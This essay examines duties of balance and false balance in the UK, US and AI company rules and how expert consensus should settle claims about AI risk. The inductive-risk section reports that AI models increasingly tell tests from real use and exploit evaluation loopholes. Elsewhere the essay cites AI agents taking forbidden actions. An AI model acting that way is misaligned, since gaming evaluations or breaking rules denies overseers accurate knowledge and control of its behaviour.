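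More investigations followed, and *How toxic Talk become Britain's most investigated channel* (2026), a New World article openly hostile to the channel, counted ten open in September, not all about climate. One concerns a guest who, with the presenter's support, dismissed a high-emissions scenario used in climate modelling as "junk numbers". The magazine argues that the programme lacked alternative viewpoints. Ofcom may first have to decide whether the argument was about policy, where the duty to include alternative viewpoints applies, or only about settled science, where it may not. If the duty doesn't apply, the complaint would have to rest on whether the programme misled people. Ofcom's inquiry into a GB News broadcast of an interview with Donald Trump uses both kinds of rule, covering due impartiality and "material misleadingness", according to Harding's *Ofcom to investigate GB News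 over Donald Trump interview*.

### Schools and universities

In English state schools, the duty to present opposing views applies to "political issues". Section 406 of the Education Act 1996 requires local authorities, governors and head teachers to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in teaching. Section 407 requires them to take reasonably practicable steps to offer pupils a balanced presentation of political issues brought to their attention. Neither section defines a political issue or mentions scientific agreement. The exemption for matters of factual consensus comes from the Department for Education's 2022 guidance.

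The leading case is *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education and Skills* (2007). The government had sent Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* to state secondary schools, and Stuart Dimmock, a school governor in Kent, asked the High Court to stop the distribution. Mr Justice Burton found that the film rested substantially on scientific research but also promoted a political programme. He ruled that schools could show the film if teachers had suitable accompanying guidance. He read "balanced" to mean "fair and dispassionate", which does not require equal time for each side.

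Burton then listed nine statements in the film that departed from mainstream science, using the IPCC's reports as his main standard. In one, Gore suggested that melting ice could raise sea levels by up to 20 feet in the near future. Burton accepted that such a rise might happen, but only over millennia. The government rewrote its guidance so that teachers would draw pupils' attention to these points.

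The nine statements matter for AI because most of them exaggerated a danger that the judge accepted as real. A teacher can use the consensus exemption only for what the consensus covers. If experts agreed that AI agents sometimes break rules, she could teach that as fact, but the exemption would not cover a predicted date for human extinction. She and her head teacher first decide whether the exemption applies. Parents can complain to the school, and *Dimmock* shows that a court may review the government's part in the decision.

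Ohio's definition of a covered topic depends more openly on politics. Senate Bill 1, which took effect in June 2025, requires the state's public universities and colleges to adopt a policy under which staff let students "reach their own conclusions" about all "controversial beliefs or policies" and do not seek to indoctrinate them. The law defines a controversial belief or policy as one that is "the subject of political controversy". Its examples include climate policies, immigration policy and abortion.

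The definition does not mention evidence or expert agreement, so a finding could in principle become "controversial" because politicians attack it. Because the definition uses "climate policies" as its example, lecturers can argue that climate science itself falls outside the law, though an explicit exemption would protect them better. The law does not require lecturers to give rival views equal time, and they may teach that a claim is well supported so long as students remain free to disagree. Each institution's trustees adopt and enforce the policy, so they are the first to decide what counts as controversial.

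### AI systems and Wikipedia

The US government's rule applies to AI models that federal agencies buy. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for large language models, the type of AI that produces text. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

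The Office of Management and Budget, which directs agencies' purchasing, issued guidance on the order in December 2025. The office told agencies to require compliance in their contracts and to get enough documentation from vendors to assess it. The agency that buys a model therefore decides whether the model complies, and may end the contract if it does not.

Neither principle requires a model to present both sides. Under the truth-seeking principle, a model could state a settled AI risk without qualification, and inventing a controversy would count against it. The case is harder if officials regard the finding itself as ideological. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma and includes acknowledgement of "systemic racism" among its examples. The order does not mention AI risk, but a vendor could worry that a later official would treat warnings about AI the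 same way.

OpenAI and Anthropic set the rules for their own models. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to take an objective point of view by default. The models should describe significant views fairly and give each attention in proportion to its support in reliable sources. A user may raise a view that lacks such support without the model having to treat it as credible, as a guest may on a programme under Ofcom's rules.

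Anthropic wants Claude to present multiple perspectives by default where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company adds that "none of this licenses false balance". It wants Claude to be reticent on questions where informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as with the shape of the Earth, Claude should generally say so plainly.

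Neither company names a body whose finding would settle a contested question. Each company decides through training which questions count as settled, and its model applies that decision in each conversation. A user who thinks an answer was unbalanced cannot appeal to an outside regulator. The companies also have an interest in how their models answer questions about AI risk, since the models may be describing dangers in the products they sell. A company might want to play down a danger that would deter customers, or emphasize how powerful its technology is.

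Wikipedia has the most exact rule about consensus. Its editors must represent the significant views found in reliable sources, in proportion to their prominence there, and may leave out the views of tiny minorities. They can state an uncontested fact directly, but to write that most scientists hold a view, they need a reliable source that "directly says" so. Fifty papers that each support the view would not be enough, because the editor would be counting papers to reach a conclusion that no source had published.

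An article could therefore cite a reliable report to say that a company found its AI agent breaking a rule. To say that "most experts agree" agents do this, the article would need a survey, an assessment or some other source that describes expert opinion. Volunteer editors settle disputes over wording by discussing them on the article's talk page.

### The four claims under each rule

None of these rules was written for the four sample claims, so the table below applies their wording by analogy. Its entries depend on the assumptions that verified cases support the claims about sexual images and forbidden actions, and that experts still disagree on the claims about biological weapons and loss of control.

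| Rule | AI sexual images exist | Agents sometimes take forbidden actions | Current models help novices make biological weapons | Substantial chance of catastrophic loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | State as fact; include other views on new laws | State as fact; include other views if the cause is in political dispute | Report the disagreement accurately; include other views if policy comes up | As for biological weapons, with a wide range of views if the matter is major |
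| English schools | Teach as fact | Teach as fact, without implying a rate | Explain what is in dispute | Present as a forecast on which experts differ |
| Ohio universities | Teach as fact | Teach as fact | Duty applies only if politically controversial | Duty applies only if politically controversial |
| US federal purchasing | Model answers truthfully | Model answers truthfully | Model acknowledges uncertainty | Model acknowledges uncertainty |
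| OpenAI and Anthropic | State plainly | State plainly | Give the main views and their support | Give the main views and their support |
| Wikipedia | State as fact from reliable sources | State as fact from reliable sources | Attribute each view to its source | Attribute estimates; claim a consensus only if a source does |

The word "other" in the first row is easy to misread. A documentary that called for a ban on nudify apps might have to include an opponent of the ban, but it would not have to include someone who denies that the apps exist.

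An Ofcom-regulated station would currently struggle to use the exemption for the remaining two claims. The *International AI Safety Report* might count among the independent reports that Ofcom tells broadcasters to consider, but it describes continuing disagreement about loss of control, which would help a complainant argue that the question is open. A station could still avoid false balance by stating precisely what the experts disagree about, instead of setting a person who predicts extinction against one who thinks AI is harmless.

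No regulator, court or publisher is known to have ruled that an AI risk claim is settled and therefore exempt from a duty of balance, or that one is contested and therefore must be presented with opposing views. The climate decisions are the nearest precedents. Unreported decisions may exist, because Ofcom closes many complaints as "assessed, not pursued" without publishing its reasons, as it first did with the five Talk programmes.

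### Accusations of false balance in AI coverage

Critics on both sides accuse journalists of giving AI's dangers the wrong weight, but few invoke a formal duty of balance.

Some think coverage exaggerates the danger. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already causes harm. It argued that such talk distracted from bias, surveillance and other problems, and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors had made a similar charge that March, in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. They objected that the letter's warnings about imagined future minds obscured the companies responsible for present harms. On this view, a programme that gives extinction the same weight as documented abuse treats speculation as equally well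 supported.

Those who fear catastrophe reply that a society can deal with more than one risk. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the distraction argument in three survey experiments, published in 2025, that showed different news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. These results are evidence against the claim that such headlines distract readers, but they cannot show whether the time editors or legislators spend on extinction comes at the expense of other AI problems, which is the part of *Nature*'s complaint that matters more for policy.

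Max Tegmark is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter. In April 2023 he argued in *Time* that society was meeting credible warnings with denial and mockery. He compared the response to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which television presenters laugh off two astronomers who have found a comet heading for Earth. He cited a survey in which, he wrote, half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. If researchers do think this, coverage that treats extinction by AI as science fiction misrepresents expert opinion.

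Sceptics have two good replies. Fewer than a fifth of the researchers invited to that survey took part, so it may not represent the field. And Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that forecasts of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, because there is no record of similar events to calculate from and no tested theory like the one used to predict a comet's path. If they are right, the fact that many experts are worried doesn't show that their estimates are sound.

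Comparisons with climate coverage also mislead because leading AI experts disagree with each other. When *Today* put Lawson beside Hoskins, it matched a former politician with a climate scientist. In AI, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the methods behind modern systems. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could threaten humanity, and LeCun has dismissed the idea. Ofcom's Lawson ruling gives no reason to call an interview with LeCun and Hinton false balance. It would become false balance if the programme used LeCun's doubts about extinction to cast doubt on sexual deepfakes, or used Hinton's authority to present a particular date for catastrophe as established.

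## When expert agreement justifies treating a claim as settled

Ofcom and the Department for Education both allow agreement among experts to end a duty of balance, but neither explains why it should. The argument behind the exemption has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Broad agreement among experts, reached through open criticism, is good evidence that a claim is true.
2. Experts agree in this way on the claim in question.
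3. Giving the claim's denial equal standing would mislead an audience.

Conclusion: the balance duty should lapse for that claim.

Philosophers have argued mostly about the first premise. In practice, being wrong about the second can do as much damage, because an authoritative body may announce an agreement that does not exist. The World Health Organization (WHO) did something close to this in March 2020, when it told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne.

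### Why agreement is evidence at all

A majority of experts can be more reliable than any one of them. Suppose 101 experts answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 60% chance of being right, and none influences another. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in the eighteenth century. But the philosopher Boaz Miller points out in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that it is unclear when real groups meet its conditions. Scientists train in the same departments and build on each other's results, so they may all have learned the same mistake, in which case adding more of them does not make the majority more reliable.

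In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller asks what best explains a group of experts' agreement on a claim. If the best explanation is that they know the claim is true, an outsider may infer it from their agreement. Miller identifies three rival explanations. The experts may be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time off a stopped watch. They may share a bias, or face misleading evidence, that keeps leading them to the same error. Or they may have agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth.

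His example of the last is a 1956 report on atomic radiation from the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists who drafted it disagreed about safe levels of exposure but presented a united front. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim expertise on radiation safety, and they doubted the public could cope with scientific uncertainty.

Knowledge becomes the best explanation, on Miller's account, when three conditions hold together:

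- The experts mean the same thing by their terms and apply the same standards of evidence (*social calibration*).
- Varied lines of evidence all seem to support the claim (*apparent consilience*).
- The people who agree are socially diverse, for instance in employer, politics and sex (*social diversity*).

Each condition is a matter of degree, and meeting all three makes knowledge likely without guaranteeing it.

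The first condition rules out agreement on vague wording. Delegates at the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo agreed on a document that left terms such as "women's empowerment" and "family planning" open to different readings. They could act together on it, but Miller denies that such an agreement could amount to knowledge. A consensus statement that "AI poses serious risks" would have the same defect.

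### Two panels that agree at 95 percent

Imagine that two panels of 100 experts each consider whether a particular AI model gives novices material help in making a biological weapon, and 95 members of each panel conclude that it does not. Members of the first panel all rely on one trial, which the model's developer paid for, while members of the second rely on five trials run by separate teams with different methods and funders.

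Suppose that each trial has an 80% chance of giving the right answer, and that both panels start out considering either answer equally likely. The first panel's single trial makes it 80% likely that the model gives no material help. Having more experts read that trial adds little, although they may catch a mistake in the analysis. For the second panel, each trial multiplies the odds by four (80% divided by 20%), so five independent trials that agree make the odds 1,024 to 1, or a probability above 99.9%. A newspaper that reported only "95% of experts agree" would describe both panels accurately but omit this difference in the strength of their evidence.

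The shared funder is a separate problem from the shared dataset. A developer could commission trials until it had five reassuring results and publish only those. They would appear whether or not the model was dangerous, so they would be no evidence that it was safe. In Miller's tobacco example, scientists agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and population studies, animal experiments and laboratory work all support them. The conclusion could still easily be false if tobacco companies had paid for all the research.

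Jacob Stegenga, a philosopher of science, thinks that good methods can deal with this without counting who belongs to the group. He sets three criteria for the process that produces a consensus. The process should include all the available evidence, assess that evidence by several relevant standards, and limit how far personal judgement can influence the result. The first panel fails the second criterion, and a process fails the first when a developer withholds bad results. Stegenga accepts that diverse groups tend to do better on the first two criteria. But according to Miller's summary, he argues that stricter methods can limit bias on their own, and that too much diversity makes bias harder to limit.

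Stegenga may be right about an ideal assessor who can see every trial, published or not. A teacher or an editor can't see everything, and neither can many AI experts, because developers hold much of the evidence about their own models. But an outsider can ask who paid for the studies and whether anyone outside the company reached the same result.

Diversity among experts does not make up for weak evidence, though. The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues from the history of science that people often converge on a theory by accident, each drawn to it by a different interest or influence. Miller gives the example of leaders of the world's orthodox religions, who disagree on basic doctrine yet all reject homosexuality. Their diversity gives that shared view no support, because they did not reach it by separately investigating a common question. The second panel is convincing because both its members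 and its evidence are varied.

### What open criticism adds

The first premise also requires agreement to come through open criticism. Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, says this involves public places to publish criticism, people who respond to it, shared standards for judging theories, and a right to take part that depends only on ability and expertise. Alvin Goldman objected that creationists with their own peer-reviewed journals might satisfy a loose reading of these norms, and that biologists who ignore creationists might violate a strict one. His objection suggests that no procedure is enough by itself to certify a claim, and that somebody still has to look at the evidence.

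Discussion can also make a group's judgement worse. Solomon cites studies in which deliberation drove groups towards more extreme views, while the philosopher Jürgen Habermas cites others in which public argument moved people towards the truth. Solomon concludes that collecting independent judgements is better than having people argue until they agree.

She is especially critical of the US National Institutes of Health, which ran a programme of conferences to produce consensus statements on disputed medical questions. She argues that a statement is premature when the evidence is too thin and redundant once the evidence is clear. A conference can help only in the interval when the evidence is sufficient but not yet clear, and the programme usually missed it. She thinks even well-timed conferences add very little, because the discoveries come from research.

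Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel reply that such conferences answer questions that arise where science meets policy rather than in ordinary research, and that they can explain the reasoning behind an answer. This reply is strong when applied to a broadcaster's duty of balance, because a broadcaster cannot read the literature and needs some public record of what it shows. A statement that tells specialists nothing new may be the first thing the broadcaster can use. Solomon herself grants that consensus statements help spread information and give it public legitimacy. Her objection that they can come too early is more serious, since such a statement may persuade outsiders that a question is closed while specialists are still working on it.

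Experts need not be unanimous for a claim to be treated as settled. Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, hold that a conclusion gets its authority from "the quality of the deliberation that produced it". They think a persistent minority that the others cannot simply dismiss improves that quality. They propose *deliberative acceptance*, in which members agree to let a conclusion stand as the group's position while accurately reporting how far they agree with it. As Miller describes the proposal, the whole group, including dissenters, would also agree that the deliberation had been adequate.

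This standard would have exposed the 1956 radiation report, whose authors hid their disagreement. It also lets journalists learn what the minority thinks and whether it considers the process fair, which is more useful than a percentage. Miller questions how realistic the standard is, and a dissenter with a commercial interest could refuse to endorse even a good process. A panel should therefore publish such a refusal without treating it as a veto.

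### Vickers's 95 percent threshold

In *What is future-proof science?*, the philosopher Peter Vickers (2022) proposes a numerical threshold that outsiders could use to decide whether a claim is settled. He considers a claim "future-proof", meaning it will last as long as science does, when at least 95% of the relevant scientific community would call it a scientific fact and that community is large, international and diverse. He says no claim that met these criteria has ever been overturned.

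Vickers deliberately avoids asking outsiders to weigh the evidence. A small panel with one funder would not meet his criteria, at least if his diversity requirement includes independence from the funder. He intends the criteria to be sufficient but not necessary, so a claim that does not meet them may still be true and well supported.

The historical record is less impressive than it sounds, partly because nobody surveyed most scientific communities of the past, so historians have to reconstruct what share of them accepted a claim. The diversity requirement also makes counterexamples easy to dismiss. Nineteenth-century physicists were confident of much that later physics overturned, and Vickers answers in his book that they were not a diverse community because about 99% of them were men. If diversity means a range of perspectives, their sex alone does not show that they lacked it. A criterion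 that can exclude counterexamples this way will have a perfect record however often scientists agree on claims that turn out to be false.

A later survey showed how much the result depends on the question. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, asked scientists in 12 countries whether science has put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. Halfway through the survey, 95.2% of respondents agreed, but this fell to 93.2% by the end, with 6,807 responses. Among physicists, 93.5% agreed, so a lack of relevant expertise does not explain the shortfall.

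On a simple reading, one of the best-established claims in medicine crossed the threshold and then fell back below it within a month. Vickers and colleagues suggest other reasons why people may not have agreed. Some scientists think nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt, and some enjoy being contrary. One explained that a virus triggers the disease but that lifestyle and other illnesses also help to cause it. Others may have ticked "neutral" to avoid answering, or may not have read carefully.

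Vickers and colleagues propose using the result, about 93% agreement on a claim nobody seriously disputes, as a baseline. If another claim also reached 93% in a survey with the same wording and the same kind of sample, that would indicate a solid consensus. Using the number this way is better than setting a fixed pass mark. They also note that anyone who wanted a very high figure for agreement on human-caused climate change could get it by surveying only people who wrote IPCC reports. A percentage therefore means little unless readers know how the question was worded and who received it.

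### How much dissent is compatible with consensus

The historian and philosopher Aviezer Tucker counts agreement as consensus only when no expert dissents. Miller offers a counterexample. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but doctors base treatment on the claim and universities teach it as fact, so it would be odd to say there is no consensus. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann add that demanding a united front before acting sets a standard science cannot meet, and may push people with legitimate doubts to keep quiet.

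An assessor can therefore discount some dissent from a wide agreement, but only for a good reason. Miller and Tucker would discount it if something other than knowledge, such as a financial interest, best explains the dissent, and if knowledge still best explains the remaining agreement. The tobacco companies' denials are an obvious candidate. The method is open to abuse because almost anyone can find a discreditable motive for an opponent's view. In AI, people accuse sceptics of protecting company profits, and accuse those who warn of catastrophe of advertising the technology's power. An assessor should first check whether the dissenter has evidence that nobody has answered, and consider motives only if there is none.

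### The WHO and airborne COVID-19

In February 2020 the WHO said in a video that COVID-19 spreads mainly through droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, that these are too heavy to travel more than about a metre, and that handwashing is the most effective protection. On 28 March it posted on social media that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne". *How did we get here*, a history of research on droplets and aerosols, records that the WHO and other agencies then accepted airborne spread only during certain medical procedures, such as putting a breathing tube into a patient. They recommended N95 masks, which filter fine particles, to health workers only for those procedures.

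The WHO corrected its position in stages. In July 2020, after 239 scientists backed a public appeal, it said it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. During 2021 it changed its public guidance to say that people catch the virus by inhaling infectious particles, and by December it was using the word "airborne".

*Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) attributes the WHO's early guidance to one group of scientists dominating the official bodies. Hospital doctors who specialized in infection control favoured the droplet theory. According to the paper, chemists and engineers who study how particles move through air were "systematically excluded from key decision-making networks and committees". Greenhalgh and her co-authors are not neutral, since they had argued for airborne spread themselves, and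 they acknowledge that some scientists still rejected it when they wrote. But the WHO's later change of position supports their central complaint that the early guidance left out important evidence.

The case does not refute the first premise, because the relevant experts did not broadly agree. It fails Miller's diversity condition and Stegenga's requirement of all the available evidence. Nor is it an exception to Vickers's record, since nobody had shown that 95% of a large and varied community regarded "not airborne" as a fact. But a broadcaster would have found the lack of agreement hard to see at the time, because the WHO, the world's leading health body, had written its denial in capital letters and agencies in several countries agreed. An editor who used the WHO's statement to exclude an engineer from a programme would have thought she was avoiding false balance.

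There were some warning signs. Japan's authorities, as Greenhalgh and colleagues describe, accepted and acted on airborne spread early, so the agreement was not international. The WHO had also flatly denied airborne spread of a disease that scientists had known for only a few months. "We have not found airborne spread outside hospitals" would have described the evidence and left room for more. Announcing a conclusion quickly was not the mistake in itself, because scientists identified the virus that causes COVID-19 in the same months, and that finding has held up.

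This history makes a declaration weaker evidence of consensus than it appears. An editor needs to know which disciplines the declaring body consulted, and whether it consulted the people most likely to find an error.

### From agreement to the end of the duty

The third premise is correct about false balance, but a programme can give the dissenter two minutes without misleading anyone if it explains that nearly all researchers reject his view. Ofcom's Lawson ruling allowed for this.

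The premise shows that a dissenter should not get equal standing, but it takes more to show that a presenter may leave the dissenter out altogether. One reason to allow this is that covering a view with no unanswered evidence behind it takes time from questions that remain open. Another is that a duty to include dissenters gives an industry an incentive to keep a controversy alive, as with tobacco.

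John Stuart Mill held that dissent is needed to correct wrong views and to justify right ones. This is a strong argument against banning dissenters from the air, but a much weaker one against ending a duty to invite them, because they can still publish and the *Larus* ruling left stations free to interview them.

### How the cost of error changes the evidence required

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A company should demand more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Heather Douglas later extended the argument to earlier steps in research, such as classifying an ambiguous tissue sample. Philosophers call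 the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*.

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to require a safeguard on an AI model that may be dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. Let *F* be the extra loss, compared with the right choice, from requiring a needless safeguard, and *M* the extra loss from omitting a needed one. Requiring the safeguard has an expected extra loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and omitting it has an expected extra loss of *p* × *M*, so requiring it is the better choice when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

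| Loss from a needless safeguard (*F*) | Loss from a missing safeguard (*M*) | Require the safeguard if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| £10 million | £190 million | 5% |
| £10 million | £10 million | 50% |
| £10 million | £2.5 million | 80% |

The evidence about the model could be identical in all three rows. If that evidence implies a 30% probability of danger, the regulator should act only in the first case.

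This is a problem for anyone counting expert opinions, because each vote combines evidence with values. If 100 experts are asked whether the model "is dangerous", one who is mainly afraid of missing a real threat may say yes at a 30% probability, while another waits for 90%. Richard Jeffrey, replying to Rudner in 1956, thought scientists should state probabilities and leave decisions to others. Douglas's work suggests they cannot keep values out completely, because judgements about error also affect how they produce the probabilities. Jeffrey's advice is still useful to a panel, since a yes-or-no vote would hide the agreement between two experts who both put the probability at 30%.

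Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner use inductive risk to identify dissent that damages inquiry. In Miller's summary, they treat dissent from a hypothesis as harmful when four conditions all hold: wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks established standards, the research avoids risks to producers at the expense of the public, and those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people. Much of the tobacco industry's campaign would meet these conditions. The test is harder to apply to forecasts of AI catastrophe, because researchers have no established standards for such forecasts that a dissenter could break. Even when dissent meets all four conditions, the hypothesis still needs evidence of its own.

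### Settled enough to act, and settled enough to stop presenting the other side

A presenter who decides whether to drop the opposing view also faces two possible errors, but they are not the regulator's errors. She may wrongly close a question that is still open, which hides a view that could be correct and costs her audience's trust if the experts change their minds. Or she may wrongly keep open a question that is closed, which is false balance. If she thinks the first error is 19 times as bad as the second, the same formula tells her to drop the opposing view only when the claim is at least 95% likely to be true. (That is a probability of truth, and has nothing to do with Vickers's 95% of scientists.)

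The presenter's threshold can stay high even when a terrible danger lowers the regulator's to 5%. The regulator must either require the safeguard or omit it, whereas the presenter can tell her audience that most experts accept the claim, that some do not, and why. False balance about a deadly risk can lead to deaths, but this kind of report avoids most of that harm without declaring the question closed. In the first row of the table, a regulator should impose the safeguard at a 30% probability of danger, but a presenter should not report the danger as established.

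Keeping these thresholds separate also protects public debate from people who manufacture doubt. Kirstin Borgerson argues that interested parties have less to gain from prolonging uncertainty if everyone understands that action requires less certainty than knowledge does. A company would then gain little by persuading the public that a risk is "not proven", because the government doesn't need proof to act.

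The evidence dilemma is about whether to act early or wait for clearer evidence. Bengio and colleagues say it arises because AI systems are improving rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Testing has also become less reliable. They report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. When tests find no evidence of a danger, that may therefore be due as much to weak tests as to a safe model.

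In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell value evidence but warn that setting the bar for regulation too high leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. Industries have used the demand for more evidence to delay regulation, as in the disputes over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. Casper and his colleagues argue that early AI regulation should aim to produce evidence, and they list 15 regulatory goals that would help governments identify and study risks.

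In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues similarly argued that policy should be informed by evidence and should also help to generate it. They recommended encouraging developers to test models before release, requiring them to disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harms after release, and protecting independent researchers who look for faults. Measures like these partly resolve the dilemma, because a government can adopt them before it knows how large a risk is, and they are useful even if the risk turns out to be small. But disclosure takes time to yield results, and a government may have to decide on a more burdensome restriction before then.

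If anything, the arguments in both proposals support continuing to present both sides of a contested claim. Where developers control the evidence and few outsiders can test it, broad agreement that a model is safe is weak evidence of safety, and broad agreement that it is dangerous may also rest on very few studies. Disclosure rules that would help a government to act would also help a broadcaster find out whether experts who agree have independent grounds for their views.

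### Tests for a settled claim

A claim can reasonably be presented without an opposing view when it passes all of the following tests. The tests apply to agreement in general. The 1964 committee's criteria for inferring a cause could be used to judge the evidence under the second test.

1. The claim is specific enough that the experts who accept it agree on what would make it false.
2. Several independent bodies of evidence support it, and it would survive the loss of any one of them.
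3. Experts in all the relevant disciplines, and in several countries, accept it. They include people whom no interested party pays.
4. Critics have had access to the evidence, and researchers have answered their main objections in public.
5. Any remaining minority is small, and a reader can find out what it thinks. If the support comes from a survey, the result is close to what the same survey finds for an undisputed claim.
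6. Whoever treats the claim as settled can say what would reopen it. Contrary evidence that independent researchers confirm would do so, as would the discovery that supposedly separate studies shared a flaw, or that the assessors had ignored a relevant discipline. A claim about current AI models needs a fresh look when developers release new ones. A critic who repeats an objection that researchers have already answered does not reopen it, and neither does a politician who rejects the finding without offering evidence.

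## How expert assessment bodies reach a joint finding

An *assessment body* is a panel that reviews existing research and reports what that research shows. Ofcom tells broadcasters to consider independent reports when they judge whether an issue is settled, so an editor who wants to leave out an opposing view will probably look for a report from such a body. Before relying on it, she should find out who chose the authors, who had the final say on the text, who reviewed it, whether governments had to approve it, and what happened when members disagreed.

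Two bodies now assess AI for an international audience: the team behind the *International AI Safety Report* and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. No government has to approve what either body writes, so their procedures are closer to those of the US National Academies than to those of the IPCC, with which people often compare the UN panel (United Nations University, 2025).

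### The IPCC

The IPCC has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Governments and observer organizations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by those governments chooses among the nominees. The authors send a first draft to outside experts, then a revised draft, with a short summary for policymakers, to both experts and governments. They have to answer every comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and answers. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors answered more than 78,000 comments.

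Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, with authors in the room. They accept the full report as a whole, without debating its wording. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke describes this as a balance in which governments help set the questions and approve the summaries, while experts stay responsible for assessing the evidence. Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

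Line-by-line approval gives delegates more power to remove a finding than to add one, because the authors can refuse wording that the full report does not support. In April 2014, delegates meeting in Berlin cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from an IPCC summary, but the charts stayed in the longer documents. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had also deleted about three-quarters of the summary's text on his subject.

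An approved sentence is strong evidence of agreement, because delegates from oil-exporting states read it, had a reason to resist it, and did not block it. The absence of a claim from the summary is much weaker evidence that scientists disagree about it, so an editor who notices an omission should check the full report.

Under IPCC rules, governments should try to reach consensus. If they fail, the IPCC explains the differing views and records them on request. Authors should describe scientific disagreements in the report, but they do not publish signed minority opinions.

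### The National Academies

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private institutions that advise the US government, often at the request of Congress or a federal agency. The sponsor pays for a study and helps define the question but does not control the answer. The Academies choose a committee of volunteers and screen them for conflicts of interest. They also post the volunteers' names for public comment, as a 1997 federal law requires.

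The committee gathers much of its evidence in public and writes its report in private. Outside reviewers criticize the draft, and the committee does not learn the reviewers' names until publication. The Academies release the report only after separate overseers have checked that the committee responded adequately to the reviewers.

A member who still disagrees can write a dissent, which the Academies print with the report. In a 2002 study of fuel-economy rules, most of the committee concluded that a shift to smaller, lighter cars had probably caused 1,300 to 2,600 extra road deaths in 1993. Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, thought the evidence too uncertain for that conclusion and explained why in an appendix. The appendix showed readers which finding was disputed and by whom, information that the geneticists left out of the Academy's 1956 radiation report.

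The drawback of this independence is that a government unhappy with an Academies report can point out that it never agreed to any of it. This is harder for a government whose delegates approved an IPCC summary.

### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and asked for a shared base of evidence about advanced AI. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the work. His team published an interim report in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

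More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The report states that the writers "jointly had full discretion over its content" under the leadership of the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, who has "ultimate responsibility" for it. The UK government chose Bengio, and its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded, but no government approves the text.

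Outside specialists review early drafts. A complete draft then goes to an Expert Advisory Panel, senior researchers, companies and civil society organizations. In 2026 the company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which build systems that the report assesses. The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate", so a company cannot remove a passage it objects to.

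Over 30 countries and international organizations nominated the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which makes the project look more like the IPCC than it is. The members gave "technical feedback only", so it would be false to say that 30 countries agreed on the findings. Bengio and colleagues warn that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, of any individual writer or adviser, or of the governments that supported it.

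An editor can fairly describe the report as the judgement of an expert team that had to face wide criticism, but cannot tell how many of its more than 100 contributors accept any particular sentence. The range of views among the people involved offers some reassurance. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who fears an AI catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such forecasts. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor is one of the writers.

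The 2026 edition names 29 countries that nominated advisers, and the United States is not among them, though many of the report's writers work at American universities and institutes. The omission doesn't weaken the science much, but it would make the report easier for a US official to dismiss.

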